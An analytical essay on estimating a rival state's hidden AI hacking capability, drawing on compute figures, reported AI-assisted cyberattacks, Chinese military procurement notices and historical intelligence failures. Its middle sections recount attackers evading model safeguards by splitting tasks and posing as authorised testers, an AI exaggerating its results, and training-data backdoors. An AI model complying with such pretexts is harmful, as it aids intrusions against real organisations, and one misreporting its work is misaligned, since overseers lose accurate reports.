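A state that steals a model's parameters avoids the cost of training it. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that China used to have limited reasons to steal AI but now has more. China could not test Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to learn its capabilities. The developers are also more tempting targets because they hold thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities. A report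 described by Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that all the new American data centres are vulnerable.

Lohn's evidence of what China has already done covers smuggled chips, recruited researchers and copied outputs, but not stolen parameters. He also notes that a spy agency would have to trust a stolen model with its most sensitive operations. Researchers have found that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model, and Chinese officials already worry about what foreign developers might have put into theirs. Because Chinese models are only months behind, the advantage from theft would also be short-lived. But a state that still wanted it would need only enough chips to run the model, so estimating its training capacity would not warn outsiders.

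Better training methods also weaken the estimate, but more slowly. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The AI Futures Project expects new methods, but not chips, to spread to secret projects, so its plan relies on growth in computing power for most AI progress. Critics of the plan worry that somebody will find a method so efficient that modest hardware is enough. One participant in that debate thinks this is unlikely, arguing that about 90% of improvements in methods depend on having a lot of computing power.

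### How few chips hacking needs

The most serious problem with the chip count is that a state can get a good hacking tool by downloading an existing model and adapting it, instead of training a new one. The table compares the computing needed, using the same assumptions as the Horinger example. The amounts for retraining and adapting are illustrative.

| Task | Operations | H100s needed | Power | Can satellites find it? |
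|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a large model from scratch | 2 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 for 11 weeks | 100 MW | Usually, unless the state hides it or splits it up |
| Retrain a model with a tenth as much computing | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 for 11 weeks | 10 MW | Borderline |
| Adapt a model with a hundredth as much | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 for 11 weeks | 1 MW | Probably not |
| Run one copy of a trillion-parameter model | – | 16 | 16 kW | No |

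The last row is based on chip memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of parameters needs 13 of them, which usually means two servers of eight. Huawei chips would use about twice as much power, but the two smaller projects would still not be visible.

It is uncertain how much computing a good adaptation takes. Z.ai's two-month upgrade from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 may have used far more than 1,000 chips. If a state needed 10,000 or more, analysts using satellite images would have some chance of finding the site, but they could not tell it apart from a commercial data centre of the same size.

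Using the finished model takes very little computing power. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 1,000 of them cost $48,000 a day, enough to pay for more than 1,100 attacks like the $42 ones in the British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro. An intelligence service would run out of worthwhile targets, or analysts to read what it stole, long before it ran out of chips. Outsiders are more likely to learn of a project this small from its staff or victims than from its electricity use.

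## What do attacks, documents and people reveal about unreleased models?

Satellites may not detect a state that adapts an existing model on a thousand chips, but the state still has to buy equipment and employ people, and it will probably want to attack someone eventually. Attacks leave the most public evidence, although nearly all of it so far concerns models that anyone can rent or download. Sources inside a project are much rarer, but they can reveal a capability that the state has never used.

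### The campaign that Anthropic caught in 2025

The most detailed public account of a state hacking with AI is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes an operation that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

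A human operator chose each target and started a program the group had written in advance. The program divided the attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to copies of Claude. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and sorted stolen data, stopping at a few points for an operator's approval. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

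That estimate rests partly on the company's records of thousands of requests, sometimes arriving several per second. No person could type that fast, so the records are good evidence of automation. They are weaker evidence of skill, because ordinary scanning software is just as fast and the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. Claude also exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

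Security specialists complained that they could not check the account. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses, which other organisations can search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders therefore could not tell whether they were victims too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in.

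Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately. He also told CyberScoop that people had built the program, which was the hardest part. The 80–90% figure covers only the attacks, so it overstates the model's share of the whole project. Klein thought the same attacks would have taken a team of about ten without the model.

He attributed the campaign to China because the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese hackers, and its targets fit the interests of the Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anyone can fake a work schedule, but it is harder to fake a link to servers that another group used years earlier. Anthropic has not published its evidence of such a link.

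The hackers' choice of Claude may reveal more about hidden capabilities than their attacks do. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could build their own and avoid detection. She concluded that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. A simpler explanation is that Claude worked better than anything the group could run itself, since the best open-weight models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025. If so, the campaign is some evidence that the group had no comparable model of its own at the time. But Chinese intelligence also uses outside contractors, and a ministry with a better model might not lend it to an expendable team.

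### Rented models and models on the attacker's own computers

Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign because every request passed through computers it controlled. It acknowledged that it can see only how Claude is used. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately sends no requests to any company, so investigators have only what reached the victim and what they can recover from the attacker's servers.

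| Evidence | Rented American model | Downloaded open-weight model | Unreleased state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | In the company's records | Only on the attacker's computers | Only on the attacker's computers |
| Account details | In the company's records | None | None |
| Commands and files on the victim's network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can investigators run the same model to compare its work? | Yes, if the company still offers it | Yes | No |

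The last row matters most for a hidden capability. If investigators recover an exploit, they can give the same task to every public model and see whether any produces something similar. If none does, the exploit could have come from a secret model, a retrained public one or a skilled person.

Investigators may learn little about the model used in an attack. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion in Taiwan in early July 2026, in which a tool running up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems in four days, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security firm that described the attack, found that the attackers had got around the model's safeguards by calling the operation an authorised test, but it could not determine which model they had used.

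Lee adds that Chinese developers, unlike American companies, do not report criminal misuse of their models, so even an attacker who rents a Chinese model may leave no public evidence.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and concluded that outsiders can see less and less as a system moves from a cloud service to local machines. They considered network traffic to the few companies that run leading models the most reliable structural place to look. A state that runs its own model produces no such traffic. They also rated nonstop activity at faster-than-human speed as a poor sign, because it is easy to mimic.

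American companies' usage records can also give early warning of what a rival is training. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale and listed the models each one had targeted. A developer that sends a model thousands of questions about exploits reveals what it wants its own next model to do well. But the companies have to recognise who is sending the questions to learn this, and Chinese developers have used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China.

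### What the attacks of 2026 show

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for managing computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that a criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale, but that mistakes probably interfered with the plan. The software's maker released a patch. Some people suspected that the criminals had used Claude Mythos, but Google thought this unlikely, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. Attackers therefore seem to have produced a zero-day exploit without Mythos only a month after Anthropic's announcement.

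The newest report, from November, is *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). It describes a system that watched for patches to widely used software, inferred what each one repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. Data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The system used both rented models and models on the attackers' own machines. Google knew this because it had recovered the code, which included a file with instructions on where to enter passwords for the rented services.

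Recovered tools like this one are the best evidence from attacks, because investigators can see how they work and which models they call. But this tool exploited flaws that vendors had already patched. That takes less skill than finding new flaws, and it does not suggest a model better than the public ones.

A tool's origin is also weak evidence of who used it. The House report mentions breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to press reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, which anybody in the world could have downloaded.

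Google based its attribution to Russian speakers on comments in the code and named no group or state. That caution is sensible because such clues are easy to fake. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics, copied features of North Korean malware, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A state could leave signs of a well-known public model in its code to hide a better one. It could also run several public models at great expense to make its attacks look like the work of a more advanced model.

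The speed and volume of attacks are even weaker evidence of an unreleased model. Lee reports that, according to the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open-source models. But Taiwan's government networks were already recording 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day in 2024. Lee also describes QScan, a scanning platform whose operators worked for a company with Chinese intelligence and military clients. Engineers there automated the search for targets years before anyone gave that job to an AI agent.

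The attacks that investigators catch are also an unrepresentative sample. Google found that the new automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. An intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's messages for years would choose stealth over speed. It could also use its model only to find flaws and write exploits, then have experienced hackers use the exploits slowly and by hand. The victim's records would then contain no sign of AI.

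### Counts of zero-days and bursts of patches

Since investigators usually can't tell how an attacker found a flaw, analysts might look for a rise in the total number of zero-days in use. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight per month in 2025 and 11 per month in the earlier part of 2026. If zero-days came to light independently at a steady rate of 11 per month, a count of 22 or more would occur by chance about once in 440 months, so something had probably changed. But the rise could have come from criminals using public models, or from defenders getting better at noticing attacks.

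A secret programme would be hard to see in such figures. Suppose a hidden model added two detected zero-days a month to a steady background of 11. The monthly count would vary randomly by about 3.3, the square root of 11, so no single month would reveal the difference. After 11 months, the model would have added 22 zero-days to a background of 121, which would vary randomly by about 11. The addition would only then be twice the random variation, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. In 2026 the background doubled within months, which would have hidden the addition. Exploits that nobody detected, or that the state never used, would not appear in the count.

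Counts of published exploits are even worse evidence. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work, and AI probably wrote them.

A state with a strong model might also reveal it by patching its own software. In March 2017 Microsoft patched the Windows flaw that the NSA's EternalBlue exploit used, without naming whoever had reported it. The reason became clear a month later, when a group that had obtained the exploit published it. Analysts could look for similar patches on a larger scale, such as dozens of unexplained fixes to software used mainly by Chinese ministries.

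They could then run several of the best public models on the unpatched version. If the models found most of the flaws, public models would be enough to explain the patches. If all of them missed most of the flaws, the finder probably had a better model or very good human researchers.

This test needs a copy of the old software, and a state can keep its internal systems away from outsiders. It can also spread its patches over a year, or save up old patches and publish them together to seem more capable than it is. If it leaves its own systems exposed to protect the secret, there are no patches to find.

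### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Documents can reveal a programme before it attacks anyone. Armies buy much of their equipment through written notices, and the House committees collected several from China. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the military issued a notice in October 2024 seeking GLM models from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and its GLM-5.3 model. The models were to run on a military office network, where the army could adapt them. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that would support DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May it asked for comments on a project to run four families of Chinese models on an internal network with no internet access.

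The notice closest to hacking, dated 10 July 2026, specified DeepSeek for a military cyber range and called for the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify any real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. An army training its defenders would also need a realistic attacker for them to practise against.

These notices show that parts of the Chinese military wanted AI for cyber operations and planned to run it where no outside company could watch. The models the buyers had in mind were all commercial. A military that already had a much better secret model would have less reason to specify DeepSeek for simulated attacks. But this is only weak evidence against such a model, because a secret unit would be unlikely to advertise its purchases, and the unit that runs the range might not know about them.

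A notice also describes what an organisation wants, which may differ from what it receives. Since foreign analysts read these notices, a state could publish misleading ones with little effort or move sensitive purchases to closed channels. A project that uses equipment the army already owns may need no new notice.

#### The visits to Zhipu

The House committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the People's Liberation Army Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's duties to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, and had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means the information is credible but not confirmed well enough for a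 firmer judgement.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 that same August. The bureau might have received the model early, or a version with better hacking skills. But the military had been seeking GLM models for nearly two years, so the visitors might equally have been ordinary customers. The report did not describe what they discussed. The visits make early access more plausible but don't show that it happened.

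The committees' Republican chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, which gave them a reason to stress Zhipu's military ties. They had also received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so they may have evidence the public has not seen.

### Patents, job advertisements and company accounts

Patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing. That is soon enough to be useful for following a submarine programme, but Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by only four to seven months on hacking tasks. By the time an application was published, public models would probably have overtaken the capability it described. China and the United States can also keep military patents secret.

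Job advertisements provide evidence sooner. A company that suddenly advertises for many people who know both model training and exploit development is probably planning to combine the two. It might be planning a defensive product, though, as Chinese security firms openly do. An intelligence service can recruit privately or advertise jobs that don't exist.

If a developer's accounts show a sharp rise in spending on computing and no better model follows, the developer may have trained one that it has not released. But failed experiments and user growth also raise computing costs. The House report notes that leading Chinese developers receive subsidised computing, which makes their accounts even harder to interpret.

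Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) tried to make this kind of monitoring systematic in *China's Advanced AI Research*. They described about 30 Chinese organisations and built a prototype "watchboard", a database meant to warn analysts of important developments. They acknowledged that they might have missed a breakthrough in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight". DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the most important Chinese developers in 2026, were founded the year after the study appeared. Analysts can add new names to such a list, but a secret project would try to keep its name hidden.

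### The papers that Georgy Flyorov could not find

A lack of publications can reveal secret research. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without any outside cause. Early in 1942 Flyorov, then an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the work had become secret, and urged him to start a Soviet bomb project.

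Flyorov was right that the Americans were working on a bomb. But the silence had begun in 1940, when physicists agreed among themselves to withhold papers that might help Germany, and he could not tell from it how far the work had progressed. He also had to rule out the more ordinary explanation that the physicists had left fission for other war work such as radar, as many had. His letter was only one reason the Soviet government restarted its uranium research that September. Its spies had been sending reports on British bomb research since the previous autumn.

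Flyorov's inference worked because many productive people stopped publishing at the same time. Suppose each of 20 researchers publishes two papers a year at random times. Together they would average 20 papers every six months, so six months without any would be almost impossible by chance, though it would show only that something had changed. A single researcher would average only one paper over six months, and a gap that long would occur about 37% of the time.

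AI companies now commonly avoid publishing valuable methods to keep them from competitors. Outsiders may also lose access to papers that researchers are still publishing at home. In 2023, for example, China restricted foreign access to parts of CNKI, its largest academic database.

It would be most suspicious if a whole group of specialists in automated hacking stopped publishing and attending conferences without joining a company. A careful state would let such people keep publishing harmless work. It could also mislead outsiders by telling a few well-known specialists to stop publishing. If a project's staff had never published, outsiders would see no change.

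### People inside the project

The Soviet Union's human sources learned far more than Flyorov did. By 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the American project, had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Vladimir Pasechnik later defected and exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme to the West.

One well-placed employee could also reveal how long a Chinese laboratory holds a finished model before releasing it. The employee might know whether the security services received the model early, how it performed and whether a separate version for hacking existed. An employee could know these things even if the state had never used the model, so human sources can reveal a capability held in reserve.

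Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. They note that both have strong precedent and can check claims about models, development practices and chip production. They think covert data centres may be hard to detect. But they assume that governments have agreed to cooperate. Without an agreement, a Chinese engineer who talked to a foreign government would be committing a serious crime and would have no protected way to report anything.

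American projects are easier to learn about. Unnamed sources told reporters about the December 2026 encryption discoveries within days of the first official warning. Former officials told Congress in July that foreign spies were targeting American AI laboratories and that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The Chinese government may therefore know more about unreleased American models than the public does.

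How soon a source might appear is very uncertain. If Biopreparat had 30,000 employees for 15 years and one of them defected with the essential facts, that is one defector per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of 100 would have about a 0.02% chance of producing one in a year. If each member instead had a 1% chance of talking each year, the team's chance would be 63%. The Soviet rate is probably too low, because Chinese AI engineers travel and change jobs more than Soviet weapons scientists did, and because it leaves out spies who were never exposed. But even at the 1% rate, the chance of finding a source within four months is only about 28%, and a hidden lead in AI may last no longer than that.

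Human sources can also lie or be mistaken. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories, and American officials cited his claims to justify the 2003 invasion. A disgruntled engineer might exaggerate a model's abilities to get asylum or money, and an honest one might repeat a manager's boast. A rival's intelligence service can send a false defector. A source who brings test results, or examples of flaws that others can check, deserves more trust than one who only describes the model.

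### Interception and access to a rival's networks

Governments also read each other's messages and break into each other's computers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed in 2014 that the NSA had broken into the networks of the Chinese company Huawei, partly to look for links between the company and the Chinese military. Similar access to an AI laboratory could answer many of the questions the Zhipu visits leave open. Messages might show who asked for a model and when they received it. The right server might hold test results or even the model itself.

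Interception works on projects that have never attacked anyone, and it does not depend on an employee deciding to talk. Eavesdroppers still have to overcome encryption, and a state that suspects its rivals are listening can send false messages. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used fake radio traffic and double agents to make Germany believe in an army group that did not exist. Genuine messages can also mislead, since a laboratory director who wants a larger budget has a reason to exaggerate results.

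The people who read such material rarely publish it. The public may see only a phrase like "moderate confidence", and outsiders then have to decide how much to trust the committee or agency that used it.

A state can also protect its model from remote spying by keeping it off the internet. In a May notice, the Chinese military asked for models on an internal network with no internet access. A foreign intelligence service that wants to know what such a model can do will usually need a person with access to the site.

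## How should the evidence be combined, and how accurate have such estimates been?

A procurement notice, a visit to a laboratory or a satellite image that shows nothing can make it somewhat more or less likely that a hidden capability exists, but none of them is conclusive. Analysts can use *Bayes' theorem*, a rule of probability, to work out how much each piece of evidence should change their estimate. Governments were estimating rivals' secret weapons long before AI, and in several cases the facts later became known, so analysts can check how accurate those estimates were.

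### How much a clean search should change an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden capability comparable to a particular American model's. Her government then searches for it and finds nothing. The search had a 50% chance of missing the capability if it exists, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it does not.

Of 100 rivals in this position, 20 would have the capability, and the search would miss ten of them. The other 80 would not have it, and the search would find nothing in 76 of those cases and raise a false alarm in four. That makes 86 clean results, and in ten of them, or about 12%, the rival would have the capability. So a clean result should lower the analyst's estimate from 20% to about 12%. An alarm would raise it to about 71%, because ten of the 14 alarms would be real.

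Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes CIA experiments that used the same rule in the form of odds:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation is if the hidden capability exists than if it does not. In the example, the prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The clean result has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 0.53, so the revised odds are 0.13, which correspond to the same 12% probability. An alarm has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10.

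An *indicator* is an observable fact with a ratio above 1. Some facts that look suspicious have a ratio close to 1. For example, firms that build defensive products also advertise for exploit developers.

In the CIA experiments, analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer updated the overall odds. Zlotnick thought this made it easier for analysts to change their minds, because they did not have to keep defending earlier conclusions. He also cited research suggesting that people judge single items of evidence better than they combine many. But analysts still had to supply the ratios and could disagree about them. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which describes CIA trials of the method, calls the Middle East results less satisfying than those of two simpler studies.

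The chance that a search would miss a real capability is the hardest number to estimate, but it can be calculated for random inspections. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret training run in the United States, spread over about 130 small sites with 16 chips each. About 235,000 places could hide such a site. Inspecting fewer than 3,000 of them at random each year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site during the two-year run. If inspectors never overlooked a site they visited, finding nothing in that time would lower an estimated 20% chance that such a run exists to about 1%.

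However, no foreign government can inspect Chinese buildings at random. Koopmanschap and Barten write that it is hard to tell from public information what intelligence agencies can achieve by combining all their methods. The 50% in the example is therefore only illustrative, so an outsider should try several values.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. The same clean search would lower a 5% estimate to about 3% and a 50% estimate to about 34%, so two analysts who agree on the quality of a search can still disagree about how likely the rival is to have the capability.

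### Shared sources, deception and old evidence

The table starts from 20% each time and changes one assumption at a time.

| Evidence | Chance that the capability exists |
|---|---|
| One clean search | 12% |
| Two independent clean searches | 6% |
| Two clean searches of the same satellite images | 12% |
| One clean search, if the rival hides so well that the search would miss it 90% of the time | 19% |
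| One alarm | 71% |
| Two independent alarms | 96% |
| Two alarms, with an even chance that the second only repeats the first | 78% |
| One alarm, if planted evidence raises the false-alarm rate to 25% | 33% |

If there is an even chance that the second alarm was copied from the first, it adds little evidence. Its likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 1.4, because a copied report would appear whether or not the capability existed. Analysts therefore need to find out where each report came from before counting them separately, since three newspaper articles that quote the same unnamed official are one piece of evidence.

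If a state can hide a capability well, a search that finds nothing is uninformative. It would be evidence for the capability only if finding nothing were more likely with a hidden capability than without one. Georgy Flyorov's inference from missing physics papers met this condition, because a secret bomb project would stop American physicists from publishing and ordinary research would not. A satellite image of a Chinese data-centre district that shows no sign of the capability usually doesn't meet it.

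Evidence also goes out of date. Zlotnick's example is the Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed it had to allow for Moscow changing its mind. AI capabilities change faster than most policies. If a rival without the capability has a 3% chance of acquiring it each month, the 12% estimate rises back to 20% in less than four months and reaches 26% after six.

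Some events influence a rival without revealing anything about it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting missiles in Cuba. He meant to prevent the missiles, so analysts should not have counted his warning as a sign that they were coming. Similarly, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos gave Chinese developers a reason to work harder, so analysts should have raised their estimates of Chinese progress for later months, even though the announcement was not evidence of that progress.

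Analysts judge a report's reliability partly by whether they already believe its conclusion, which Zlotnick thought was perhaps the most difficult problem. For example, refugees from Cuba reported seeing objects that looked like missiles. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish had a reason to dismiss these reports, and dismissing them left him with no evidence against his view.

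### Counting German tanks

The most successful estimates of a hidden quantity came from serial numbers. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how American analysts in London began collecting the markings on captured German equipment in early 1943, then compared their results with German records after the war.

In the simplest version of the problem, a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an army captures some of them at random. If *k* is the number of captured tanks and *m* is the highest number among them, the standard estimate of total production is

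*N* ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

Suppose the army captures five tanks, numbered 14, 37, 58, 83 and 90. The estimate of total production is 90 + 90/5 − 1, or 107. The army has not seen 85 of the numbers up to 90, which makes an average gap of 17 below each captured number, and there is probably a similar gap above the highest one. The army can also calculate how uncertain the estimate is. If the factory had made more than about 164 tanks, there would be less than a 5% chance that all five captured numbers were 90 or lower.

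Real tank numbers were messier because the Germans gave each manufacturer blocks of chassis numbers and often left the end of a block unused. The analysts noticed that captured numbers clustered in the lower part of each hundred and corrected for it. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because they ran in one or two unbroken series.

| Tanks built per month | True figure | Estimate from serial numbers | Ordinary Allied estimate |
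|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The ordinary estimates were the combined view of American and British intelligence. Ruggles and Brodie explain that secret sources and interrogations produced so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for any level of output at any factory. Analysts therefore chose whatever number seemed reasonable, and after Germany's victories in Poland and France, a very large number seemed reasonable.

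Before the Normandy landings, the analysts had only two Panther tanks to examine. Each rubber tyre on the tanks' wheels was marked with the number of the mould that had shaped it. The analysts used these numbers to estimate how many moulds existed, and British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could produce. From this they estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, when the true figure was 276.

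The method also failed in some cases. It produced an estimate of 18,000 V-1 flying bombs for June and July 1944, but Germany had probably built no more than 6,000. The estimate of parts was correct, but a shortage of sheet metal had delayed final assembly. Collectors in the field had neglected assault guns, and the estimates for these were 71% too low in 1942 and 62% too low in 1943. Separate estimates of gun production indicated the right level, but the analysts did not adopt them.

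Counting AI chips carries the same risk as counting V-1 parts. An analyst could count the chips correctly and still not know how many were used to make a finished hacking model. The model has no serial number, and its owner can copy it without buying more parts. The German serial numbers were also unusually trustworthy, because manufacturers used them to trace faults and order spare parts. A state that expects foreigners to count its chips has more reason to mislead them.

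### Four estimates that went wrong

These four cases help show why such estimates fail, but they cannot show how often, because they are famous partly for their large errors.

| Subject and date of estimate | What analysts expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb (July 1948) | Most probably mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest | A test on 29 August 1949 |
| Soviet heavy bombers (1957) | 250–450 in 1959 | Analysts cut the forecast to 100–150 a year later |
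| Soviet long-range missile launchers (February 1960) | 140–200 in mid-1961 | 4 |
| Iraqi weapons (October 2002) | Chemical and biological weapons and a revived nuclear programme | No significant stockpiles and no revived programme |

#### The Soviet bomb and mirror-imaging

*Mirror-imaging* means assuming that a rival will act as one's own side would. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that the CIA used the American bomb project as its timetable for the Soviet one. That timetable made too little allowance for the help the Soviets got from espionage, captured German scientists and published American information. The Soviets also had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

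In October 1946, the CIA first estimated that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Further analysis made the estimates more precise but less accurate. The July 1948 memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, before the earliest date in either estimate. Analysts had repeated the mid-1953 estimate five days before the test, and, according to the National Security Archive, they repeated it again three days before President Truman announced the test. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American project, predicted it would take the Soviets 20 years, and Truman thought they would never build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks.

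The CIA had good evidence against its own view. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use on such a scale except in making uranium metal, so the report had a very high likelihood ratio. The analysts still concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly, because they trusted prewar geological surveys suggesting that the Soviets had too little uranium for a large programme. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals.

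The CIA also assumed that Western export controls were holding the Soviets back. Analysts who estimate Chinese AI capability from chip shortages could make the same mistake. A chip shortage is a good reason to expect slower progress. But if a Chinese model performs better than the chip count seems to allow, analysts should question the count or their assumptions about training.

#### The bomber gap and worst-case reasoning

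At a Soviet air display in 1955, the same ten or so Bison bombers apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, Western observers counted at least 20 and inferred that the Soviet Union might have up to 40. The display probably included every Bison in existence. Analysts concluded that a rapid build-up was under way and overestimated Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957.

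The deception worked partly because it matched what analysts already expected. They thought the Soviet Union had to rely mainly on bombers to attack the United States and would therefore build many. In their 1956 estimate, they did warn that the figures described forces the Soviets could acquire and probably would, and that nobody could be confident about 1959. But people who quote such figures can easily mistake what a rival could build for what it will build.

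*Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House comparison of two successive estimates, noted that by 1958 analysts thought the Soviets had given up on a rapid build-up with their existing bombers. The Soviet Union had chosen to concentrate on missiles and eventually built fewer than 100 Bison bombers.

#### The missile gap and institutional interest

In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, reports that CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The Soviets had tested one such missile repeatedly, so American intelligence assumed that they would deploy it widely. The lower forecasts matched the output of one factory, and the higher ones matched the output of two. But the missile was large, hard to handle, and unable to stay fueled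 for long, so the Soviets decided to deploy very few and wait for a better design.

The American armed services disagreed about Soviet missile numbers in ways that suited them. For mid-1963, the Air Force predicted 700 missiles, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. A larger Soviet force strengthened the Air Force's case for its own bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Parkinson and Potter say the 36 dissenting footnotes in the 1960 estimate supported the services' short-term interests. The actual number of launchers in mid-1963 was 91, so the Army and Navy came closest. But a low number also suited them, so this does not show that they had reasoned better.

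Similar interests affect estimates of AI. A security firm sells more protection if customers fear a foreign model, and an American AI company may get more favourable rules if it seems to be in a race. Their evidence may still be true, but analysts should ask whether the organisation would have reported the opposite finding, and give more weight to results that others can repeat.

By 1960 the main dispute was over what it meant that nobody had found any missile bases. American analysts had examined about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the known test range. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, calculated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They thought so large an effort would have left visible signs, and the United States had seen none. The Air Force replied that intelligence collection was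 missing the evidence.

The Air Force had a point, since American spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. But Proctor and Inlow reasoned correctly about likelihoods. A lack of signs is strong evidence against a programme that would need half a million workers, but weak evidence against one that would need a few hundred. Similarly, failing to find data centres counts against a huge training project but hardly against a small one.

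Satellite photographs and a Soviet officer who spied for the West ended the dispute. In September 1961 American intelligence reduced its estimate of the current number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

#### Iraq and treating silence as proof

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and probably up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and that it could have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. The WMD Commission, the official inquiry, concluded in its *Case Study* that all of these judgements were wrong.

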